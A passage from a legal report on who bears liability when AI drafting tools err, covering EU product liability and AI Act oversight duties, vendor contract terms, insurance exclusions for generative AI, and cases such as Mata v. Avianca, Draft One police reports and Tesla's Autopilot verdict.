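Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. By Reed Smith's count in about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry's draft on December 4, with no government bill before parliament. At least four countries had therefore finished by early December, and possibly more.

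The delay matters because a patient cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, she would have to sue under the existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for her losses.

National versions of the directive should be nearly identical, since it generally forbids stricter or weaker rules. They may differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Finland excludes and Germany mostly keeps. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

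### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly. Authorities can fine companies that break it, but the Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. For high-risk systems, it divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the warfarin case, the integrator is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

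Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists further duties, including monitoring the system and ensuring data quality. If a risk appears, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The data quality duty covers the inputs that the deployer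 controls. A hospital that chose to exclude medication lists from a high-risk drafting tool might therefore breach Article 26, while a hospital that could not change the integrator's filter would have a good defence.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division, arguing that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn physicians about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many messages they must answer in an hour. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. A regulator might interpret "necessary support" to include enough time to read each draft, but the Act sets no minimum.

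### Which drafting tools are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. A tool that recommends treatment could qualify, but a typing aid or a scribe that only transcribes probably would not. A scribe that summarises or suggests diagnoses would qualify only if its device class required that assessment. The Commission has proposed moving some medical software into lower classes, which could also remove that software from the high-risk category.

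The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The areas include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the annex covers only particular uses within each area. For example, it covers emergency patient triage but not answering ordinary patient messages, and AI that helps a judge interpret the facts or the law but not a program that drafts briefs for private lawyers.

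Software that drafts police reports is harder to classify. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that evaluates the reliability of evidence for the police, but a vendor would say that its program only turns audio into a first draft. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A vendor could try to use that exemption, although drafting a report that shapes a prosecution is more than clerical work.

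None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the rules for uses in Annex III to December 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, which would include medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published one of the standards in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

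The delay also affects lawsuits. Once Article 14 applies, a patient could argue that a tool designed without proper oversight broke a mandatory safety requirement, and ask the court to presume that the tool was defective. Until then, she can use the new product liability rules but can't base that presumption on a breach of Article 14. A hospital's breach of Article 26 would not trigger the presumption, because that article concerns how the hospital uses the product. The breach could still be evidence of negligence under national law.

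### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Unlike the product directive, it could have helped claimants sue hospitals and recover financial losses that national law compensates.

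The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after stating in its work programme for that year that it foresaw no agreement. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. The product directive leaves a gap at those stages, because a company has a defence if it has not yet put its product on the market or into service. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede, replied in the debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, Stanciuc reports. Interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*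 (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system.

Kokalari's answer does little for someone who has already suffered a loss, since the AI Act does not compensate anyone. A stronger argument for the withdrawal is that the revised product directive now helps people with physical injuries, and national courts have long experience with negligence. However, the client with the invented citations must still prove a purely financial claim without the directive's help. The warfarin patient must also still rely on national rules if she needs the hospital's logs to show that it chose to withhold medication lists.

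The withdrawn directive might not have helped her either. Its recitals excluded damage that followed from a person's own assessment and action when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such a case is no harder to prove than one without AI. That holds for her claim against the physician, who sent the reply and could have checked the chart, but not for her claim against the hospital, because she would have to find out what the software left out and who decided to leave it out.

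## Contracts and insurance

A court decides what each party owes the patient, but a contract can then shift much of that cost to someone else. The patient in the warfarin case never agreed to the integrator's terms, so those terms do not limit what she can claim from the integrator. But they can still prevent her hospital from making the integrator reimburse what it pays her.

Large companies and hospitals negotiate their contracts privately, and Epic's contracts for its drafting tool are not public. But several AI companies publish their standard terms, which are a reasonable guide to what a customer gets without negotiating.

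### Clauses in the standard terms

Vendors' terms usually make the customer responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to tell their users that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the output's accuracy. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must exercise independent judgement without relying "primarily or solely" on the output, and must not use it to analyse medical images. Both conditions closely follow the criteria that exempt clinical decision support from American medical device law, so they may help keep the product outside that law as well as protect OpenAI from customers' claims.

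AI scribe vendors set similar terms. Abridge, an American scribe company, makes medical advice and diagnosis the clinician's responsibility. Heidi Health's *Usage Policy* holds users responsible for errors even if they used Heidi's own features to verify the output.

These clauses add little to the physician's existing duty to her patient. They might even help the patient in a suit against the vendor, because they are written evidence that the vendor expected some of the output to be wrong.

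The terms then limit the vendor's warranties, or promises about quality. Anthropic and Abridge supply their services "as is" and do not promise accurate output. Abridge does promise that its software will substantially match its user documentation. Heidi Health makes the same promise in its *Master Services Agreement* (2026), a contract for institutions, but the only remedy is for Heidi to correct the problem or, if it cannot, to refund unused fees when the customer leaves. The hospital in the warfarin case could point to a broken promise if an integrator's documentation stated that its tool sent the medication list with every drug question, but it would have much less to rely on if the documentation did not mention the list.

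Most of the terms also exclude indirect or consequential losses, such as lost profits. It is often unclear whether damages that a hospital pays to a patient count as indirect, and if they do, the hospital may recover nothing. A hospital with any bargaining power should have the contract classify those damages as direct.

The terms also cap any remaining claim, typically at one year's fees. They contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Heidi Health's *Heidi Terms of Use* (2026), which individual clinicians accept online, differ from its institutional contract in one important respect.

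| Terms | Usual cap on the vendor's liability | Claims the vendor covers for the customer | Claims the customer covers for the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Claims about the customer's inputs, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules |
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments | Intellectual property | Claims about the customer's application or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
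| Abridge, for clinicians | $1,000 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | None | Claims arising from the clinician's breach of the terms |
| Heidi Health, for institutions | 12 months' fees, or double for privacy breaches | Intellectual property | Patients' claims about the customer's conduct, except to the extent that Heidi's negligence or misconduct caused them |
| Heidi Health, for individuals | 12 months' fees | None | Patients' claims about the clinician's conduct, except to the extent that Heidi's unlawful or wilful misconduct caused them |

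An institution does not have to pay for Heidi's negligence, but the exception for individual clinicians does not mention negligence. Read literally, a family doctor might have to reimburse Heidi for a patient's claim even if Heidi's carelessness helped cause it. Courts are often reluctant to read an indemnity that way unless the wording is very clear, but the doctor would need a lawyer to argue this.

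The liability caps in the Anthropic, OpenAI and institutional Heidi terms do not apply to indemnities. A customer's promise to cover the vendor is therefore unlimited, while the vendor's liability for a bad draft is normally capped at a year's fees.

### Who keeps the loss in the warfarin case

Companies often pass their suppliers' terms on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind customers to Anthropic's terms and repeat its warning about accuracy. Abridge's terms personally bind a clinician who joins through a hospital, whatever the hospital has agreed. Such terms can pass the duty to check the output from the developer to the physician without giving the physician any information about what the model received.

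Suppose the patient wins $500,000 from the hospital, which pays the integrator $100,000 a year for the drafting tool. Under a typical cap of one year's fees, the hospital could recover at most $100,000 from the integrator and would bear the other $400,000. To recover anything, the hospital would have to prove that the integrator broke the contract or was negligent, and that the patient's damages were not an excluded indirect loss. A physician in solo practice who paid $1,200 a year for the same tool could recover at most $1,200. Suing for negligence would not usually avoid the cap, because these caps cover negligence too.

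The integrator would probably recover little from OpenAI, because OpenAI never promised accurate output and the integrator's own filter removed the medication list. The liability cap might not matter, since the integrator may pay OpenAI millions of dollars a year. Under the May 2025 terms, the integrator would have to cover OpenAI's costs if the patient sued OpenAI over the integrator's application. Anthropic's terms could have a similar effect, because a complaint about a missing medication list is arguably a claim about the customer's inputs.

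The patient could avoid the cap by suing the integrator directly, but the integrator might then ask the hospital to reimburse it. If the hospital's contract with the integrator had the same patient-claim clause as Heidi's institutional agreement, the hospital would not have to pay for the integrator's negligence. But strict product liability does not require negligence, so an integrator held strictly liable could argue that the clause did not apply. Hospitals should ask for a clause that also covers defective products.

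A liability cap may also not apply if the vendor was grossly negligent. OpenAI's agreement and Heidi's institutional contract both make this exception, and courts in many places refuse to enforce caps in such cases. If several hospitals had told the integrator in writing that its tool answered drug questions without a medication list, and the integrator had done nothing, the hospital could argue that the cap no longer applied.

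### Why vendors cover copyright claims but not wrong answers

Large AI companies have accepted some responsibility for what their models write. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others in offering to cover business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's current promise has no cap, but it excludes claims arising from a customer's changes to the output.

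None of the published terms from Anthropic, OpenAI, Abridge or Heidi offers similar cover for a patient injured by a wrong answer. Private contracts can be more generous. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that some vendors now cover some other claims over output, which may include defamation, privacy violations and breaches of regulations, but its examples do not include patient injury. The briefing also reproduces a clause that keeps the vendor liable for output that falls below an agreed standard of accuracy or contains material errors directly attributable to the vendor's platform. Such a clause could be valuable to a hospital, but it is a promise about quality, and the hospital would still need to check whether the liability cap applied to that promise.

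There is a sensible reason for treating the two risks differently. The developer is better placed to judge the copyright risk because it chose the training data, which customers cannot inspect. The danger of a wrong answer depends heavily on how the customer uses it. For example, an error about ibuprofen could be harmless in a novel but fatal in a message to a patient.

That reason is weaker for an integrator that sells a tool specifically for answering patients. The integrator knows how the tool will be used, writes the default prompts and can test them. It could offer to cover injuries caused by its own filter and exclude those caused by settings the hospital had changed. The copyright promises suggest that vendors will accept open-ended risks if enough customers would otherwise hesitate to buy.

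### Hold-harmless clauses since 2009

Health-record companies used similar terms long before they sold AI. In 2009 Ross Koppel, a sociologist, and David Kreda, a software designer, criticised "hold harmless" clauses in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Dear fellow physicians, nurses and other clinicians* (2009), a blog post about their article, quotes their conclusion that contracts and the law left vendors "virtually liability-free".

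Vendors argued that because they could not practise medicine, clinicians should be accountable for spotting errors caused by faulty software. Koppel replied that clinicians cannot foresee some of those errors, according to RT Magazine's *HIT Manufacturers Deserve More Liability for Medical Errors*. The missing medication list is a good example. A Penn Medicine news release refers to "hold harmless/learned intermediary" clauses, so the idea that the clinician's role protects the manufacturer from liability had already spread from drugs to software.

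In late 2010, a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association released a report that called the clauses unethical (Aller and Weiner, 2011, *Newsbytes*). The report, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*, by Goodman, Berner and colleagues, had authors from GE Healthcare and Siemens as well as universities, so the criticism did not come only from the vendors' opponents.

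Heidi's terms still require customers to "indemnify and hold harmless" the company against some patients' claims. The institutional version has an exception for the company's own negligence, which makes it fairer than a blanket clause.

Koppel also objected to contracts that stopped hospitals from telling even other users of the same software about its faults. Reporters later obtained 11 contracts with six of the largest health-record vendors, and all but one contained a clause that could keep such information from the public. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 restricted this practice. To keep federal certification, developers of health-record software generally may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it.

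That rule does not apply to a company that sells only an uncertified AI scribe. Abridge's clinician terms forbid users to publish test results or comparisons with other products without Abridge's written consent. A clinic that accepted those terms and repeated the test by Fox and colleagues on its own scribe would need that consent to publish the error rate. Heidi's terms for individuals prohibit any act that would harm Heidi's reputation, while its institutional contract allows good-faith feedback and reviews. Such restrictions could also hide earlier complaints like the one that put the vendor on notice in *Lowe*.

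### What a hospital should ask for

In the slides *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Stanford scholar Mello advises healthcare organisations to take advantage of a buyer's market by bargaining for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, information and support for monitoring the tool, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the tool's terms of use will not apply. The last item is easy to overlook, but without it a hospital's physicians could click through terms that contradict the contract it negotiated.

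An indemnity protects a hospital only if the vendor can pay, so the vendor's insurance matters. Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer, says in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026) that 85% of investment in healthcare AI goes to start-ups. A start-up may be unable to pay a $5 million claim that it promised to cover. The American Medical Association supports requiring developers to carry insurance. ArentFox Schiff recommends that the contract specify minimum coverage amounts and name the hospital as an additional insured, which can give the hospital its own rights under the vendor's policy. It also reports that parties may negotiate higher caps on liability for patient harm.

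Monitoring information would probably do more than an indemnity to prevent the warfarin injury. Mello suggests asking a vendor what it would tell users to look out for. The hospital should also ask which facts the model receives for each type of message and request a record of every change to the prompts. One of ArentFox Schiff's sample clauses requires the customer's written approval before the vendor changes the underlying model. A vendor with hundreds of hospitals would struggle to keep a different model running for each, so advance notice and time to test the new version are more realistic. Even these weaker terms would have helped Emory with its upgrade in April 2026.

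Small practices have little chance of getting these terms. A vendor that earns $1,200 a year from a doctor will not accept a $1 million risk, and would lose little if the doctor went elsewhere. It also will not pay a lawyer to negotiate with each doctor. Users cannot amend Abridge's clinician terms "under any circumstances", though Abridge can. Practices could get better terms by buying together, because a large buyer can negotiate. Heidi advertises an NHS procurement that covers 70,000 clinicians and more than 1,200 general practices.

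Clinicians who must accept a vendor's standard terms can still read them. In the essay *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, the psychiatrist Silvertooth (2026) recommends turning each disclaimer into a task. For example, "Output may contain errors" means that the clinician has to check for errors. This takes ten minutes and could correct a false sense of security.

### How malpractice insurers treat AI drafts

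Malpractice insurance will usually pay most of what the physician or hospital cannot recover from the vendor. These policies cover claims over professional services, which include answering a patient's question, even if AI wrote the answer. In late 2023, *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers*, from the law firm Covington, found that insurers had not yet revised their policies for AI. The firm thought existing policies might still cover AI risks that resembled human ones, but warned that insurers often exclude new risks or limit what they pay for them.

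The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, told Medical Economics (2025) that it "would still defend and potentially indemnify" a physician if AI had played a role in a claim. She said some other insurers were introducing special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, and that these terms may distinguish FDA-approved tools from experimental ones. That distinction would suit an AI device that reads scans, but it could leave a physician unsure whether a drafting tool that the FDA does not regulate is covered. ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, also warns in *AI in Healthcare* (2025) that policies written before AI may not fit it.

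An indemnity to the vendor may be uninsured, because many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. A doctor who accepted Heidi's individual terms might be insured against a patient's claim but not against Heidi's demand for reimbursement. Before accepting such terms, a practice should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers the indemnity.

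A malpractice insurer that pays the patient can usually take over the hospital's rights against the integrator. It gets no better rights than the hospital had, so the same cap applies. In the earlier example, the insurer could recover at most $100,000 of the $500,000. It might try to recover the rest by raising premiums, in which case hospitals and physicians would pay for a fault in the integrator's software.

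### The generative AI exclusions of January 2026

Commercial general liability insurance covers a business for injuries to other people, among other things. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. InterWest Insurance Services' *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies* describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to insurance for products and completed work.

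An AI drafting tool clearly meets the definition of generative AI given in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, which covers any trained system that can "create content or responses", including text.

Insurers do not have to use the forms. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but this does not show how many policies contain them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were also spreading to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional and technical mistakes.

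The general liability exclusions should affect physicians less than vendors, because physicians rely mainly on malpractice insurance for claims by patients. An integrator may depend on general liability insurance if its product injures someone. If that insurance excludes the claim, its errors-and-omissions policy may not cover it either, since technology companies' policies often exclude bodily injury. A hospital that follows Mello's advice should therefore read the exclusions in the vendor's policies, because a certificate can show $10 million of cover even if neither policy covers a patient injured by an AI draft.

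Insurers and their customers will probably disagree about what the exclusions mean, as *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts. The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to injuries arising out of generative AI. In the warfarin case, the integrator's insurer would point out that a language model wrote the bad advice. The integrator could reply that the fault lay in its filter, which is ordinary software, and that a physician approved the message. Courts often require only a loose connection for an injury to "arise out of" something, which favours the insurer. But they also tend to resolve real ambiguities in an exclusion against the company that wrote it.

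### New insurance for AI errors

The law firm Fenwick compares these changes with the history of insurance for cyberattacks. Older policies didn't mention cyberattacks, so insurers added exclusions and then sold separate cyber policies. AI insurance may develop the same way, but the new products are still limited. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes a generative AI addition to AXA XL's cyber policy that can cover liability for breaking rules such as the EU's AI Act, but would not cover an injury such as a bleeding ulcer. GARP also mentions Relm, a specialist insurer with policies for AI companies.

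Armilla, a start-up, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected and cause losses. An insurer that pays only if accuracy falls below an agreed level has to measure accuracy, which could reveal a bad update before it hurts anyone. But the tool in the warfarin case might have met its target, since overall accuracy can be high even when a tool does poorly on drug questions.

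## What happened with other tools that a person supervises

Insurers pricing the risk of AI drafts have no malpractice judgment to rely on, but they can look at other tools that a person is supposed to supervise. Judges have punished lawyers for errors in AI-drafted briefs. A jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, and federal prosecutors pursued a health-record company over the alerts it showed to physicians. AI-drafted police reports have so far led to new laws but no judgments against anyone.

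### The lawyer who signed in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had a research service with limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions that would help, and it invented some. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document citing them. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that LoDuca had simply trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

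LoDuca was in much the same position as a physician who approves a draft, since he signed fluent text he had not written. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule also makes the law firm jointly responsible for violations, except in exceptional circumstances. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

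Castel was punishing the lawyers for more than failing to check the cases. Avianca's lawyers had reported that they could not find the cases, and the court had ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got extra time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel found bad faith, and said the record would look quite different if the lawyers he was punishing had admitted the problem promptly. *Mata* therefore doesn't show what a court would do to someone who approved a bad draft in a hurry and admitted it the next day.

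A Rule 11 penalty also differs from malpractice damages because it is meant to deter lawyers, not to compensate anyone. The court can impose it even if the false citations had no effect on the case. The nearest medical equivalent is discipline by a medical board.

### Errors from specialist legal software

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) involved professional tools, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 was a general chatbot not built for legal research. Trent Copeland, a lawyer, used Google Gemini and two tools from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to help write an outline for a brief. He sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used AI, and they copied some of its citations into the brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist, according to the order filed in the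 U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, wrote the order. He could not find two of the decisions cited in the brief and emailed the lawyers. They removed those two and sent the brief back with about six other AI errors still in it. Wilner discarded the brief and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer because he considered the affair a "collective debacle". The client paid nothing, but Wilner refused her requests for evidence even though he thought she was clearly not at fault.

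K&L Gates sensibly blocked its lawyers' access to tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training on the specific tool. The policy failed here because a trusted colleague emailed the AI text without labeling it. A hospital could have the same problem if a physician relied on a colleague's note without knowing that an AI scribe had drafted it.

Wilner never established which product had made the mistakes. Copeland said he did not know whether one of the research tools was wrong or he had copied something incorrectly. The source of the mistakes would matter a great deal in a claim against Thomson Reuters or Google, but it didn't affect the sanctions, because the lawyers had to check the citations wherever they came from.

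The source of the errors was clearer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his prison sentence, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations were invented. It also claimed that the court had reversed an increase in another defendant's sentence, when it had upheld the increase.

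The court removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. Farris has to wait while a new lawyer prepares new briefs. The opinion imposed nothing on Thomson Reuters, which was not a party.

Like many of the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, Howe edited the draft but left the errors in. He had an easier way to check it than most physicians do, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a quotation.

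Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if the tool is designed for legal work and experience gives good reason to rely on it. But the lawyer remains fully responsible for the work and must review AI output before filing it in court, including checking whether it omits controlling authority. The Sixth Circuit, which cites the opinion, warns lawyers to learn how a tool can go wrong even if a trusted company sells it.

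The duty to look for authority that a brief omits is the closest legal counterpart to the warfarin case. Checking every citation in the brief will not reveal the omission. The lawyer has to know the subject or research it independently, just as the physician has to open the medication list.

Courts sometimes sanction only some of the people who approved a filing. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in a 2025 brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. A physician who had no realistic time to check a draft might hope for similar leniency from a medical board. The lack of time would help less in a malpractice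 case, where the patient is asking for compensation.

### The number of cases and the vendors' position

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions about invented material in court filings. It contained 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him on November 23. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth had 117 by the time of the profile. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

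The total includes people who represented themselves, so it is not a count of careless lawyers. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed. A made-up case is fairly easy to notice because the judge cannot find it, but a misleading summary of a real case, like the one in *Farris*, takes more work to catch. Recent figures may rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions.

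No legal-AI vendor is known to have paid for an error in a brief that a lawyer approved, though some had made promises that seem to expose them to legal claims. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares old and new versions of the vendors' websites. In 2024 LexisNexis published a post about its "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", and later changed the title to describe the citations as "trustworthy". Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, said that the tool "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters was more careful, saying that its own tool avoided hallucinations but telling lawyers to check the sources.

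One lawyer defended a faulty filing by quoting LexisNexis's assurance. The court still fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar. This is consistent with Rule 11, under which the lawyer, not the vendor, certifies the filing. The lawyer could in theory sue the vendor over the false assurance, but would have to overcome the disclaimers and liability caps in the contract. Few people would pay for a lawsuit to recover $3,500, so the lack of judgments against vendors may reflect the small sums more than whether the vendors were at fault.

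DoNotPay, a seller of legal AI, agreed to pay $193,000 under a Federal Trade Commission order that became final in 2025. It had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" to consumers, and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. The case concerned the company's advertising, not an error in a particular document, and its customers had no lawyer reviewing the drafts.

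In a pending case in Chicago, the insurer Nippon Life goes further and seeks to make a model developer, OpenAI, pay the cost of responding to a user's filings. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her that she could not reopen it. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports the complaint's allegation that she turned to ChatGPT and filed 21 motions with its help. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that Nippon relies on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, not the 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that the people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

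Even a win for Nippon against OpenAI might not help someone injured by a draft that a professional approved. No lawyer reviewed Dela Torre's motions, so OpenAI could argue that a licensed professional's approval makes the injured person's case different.

### Draft One and the missing first drafts

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first draft of a police report. The draft contains marked gaps where the officer must add details before editing and signing it. Supporters say Draft One saves time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

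The model works from sound alone, so if a suspect silently drops a knife, the draft will omit it unless the officer adds it. Unlike a physician covering a colleague's inbox, the officer was present, and the recording lets others check the report later. But an officer who reads a fluent account before writing anything might start to remember the incident as the draft describes it. That could affect testimony at trial, where jurors may have little besides the officer's word.

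Axon designed Draft One not to keep the original draft. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that this hides which parts the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. If a report turned out to be false, the officer could blame the software and nobody could check. An Axon product manager defended the design by saying stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Storing drafts would create work, because prosecutors must give the defence certain evidence, but a defendant who suspects that the report is wrong has a strong interest in seeing the draft.

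A better argument for deleting drafts is that a defence lawyer could use an error the officer had properly fixed to make the officer seem unreliable, even though everyone corrects rough drafts. A court can deal with that by letting the officer explain the correction, but it can do little once the draft has been deleted.

California passed a law requiring police departments to keep AI drafts of their reports. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 524, on October 10, 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 524*, lists the main duties. A report written wholly or partly with AI must name every AI program used and say that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep an audit trail, and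 it must keep the first draft, meaning the text the AI produced on its own, for as long as it keeps the official report. The law also bans vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give to the AI, EFF reports.

A 2025 Utah law also requires police to disclose when they use generative AI in a report, and requires the officer to certify that they have reviewed it. Both states leave the officer responsible for accuracy. SB 524 gives vendors duties concerning data but does not require Axon to show that officers catch Draft One's mistakes.

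No court is known to have held Axon liable for an error in a report. Someone wrongly arrested because of such an error would more naturally sue the officer and the department. SB 524 would make that claim easier to investigate, because a lawyer could compare the recording, the AI's draft and the signed report. A similar rule for hospitals would help the patient in the warfarin case show that her physician had sent the draft unchanged. To learn why the draft was wrong, she would also need the prompt, which shows that the model never received her medication list. A rule for hospitals should therefore require them to keep the prompt as well as the model's output.

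### Tesla's share of the blame in *Benavides*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

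McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road, and he settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure that drivers kept watching. They also said that the name "Autopilot" and public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, encouraged people to trust the system too much. McGee's testimony that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle supported their case.

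On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, about a third of the $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla therefore owed far more as punishment for its own conduct than for its share of the victims' losses.

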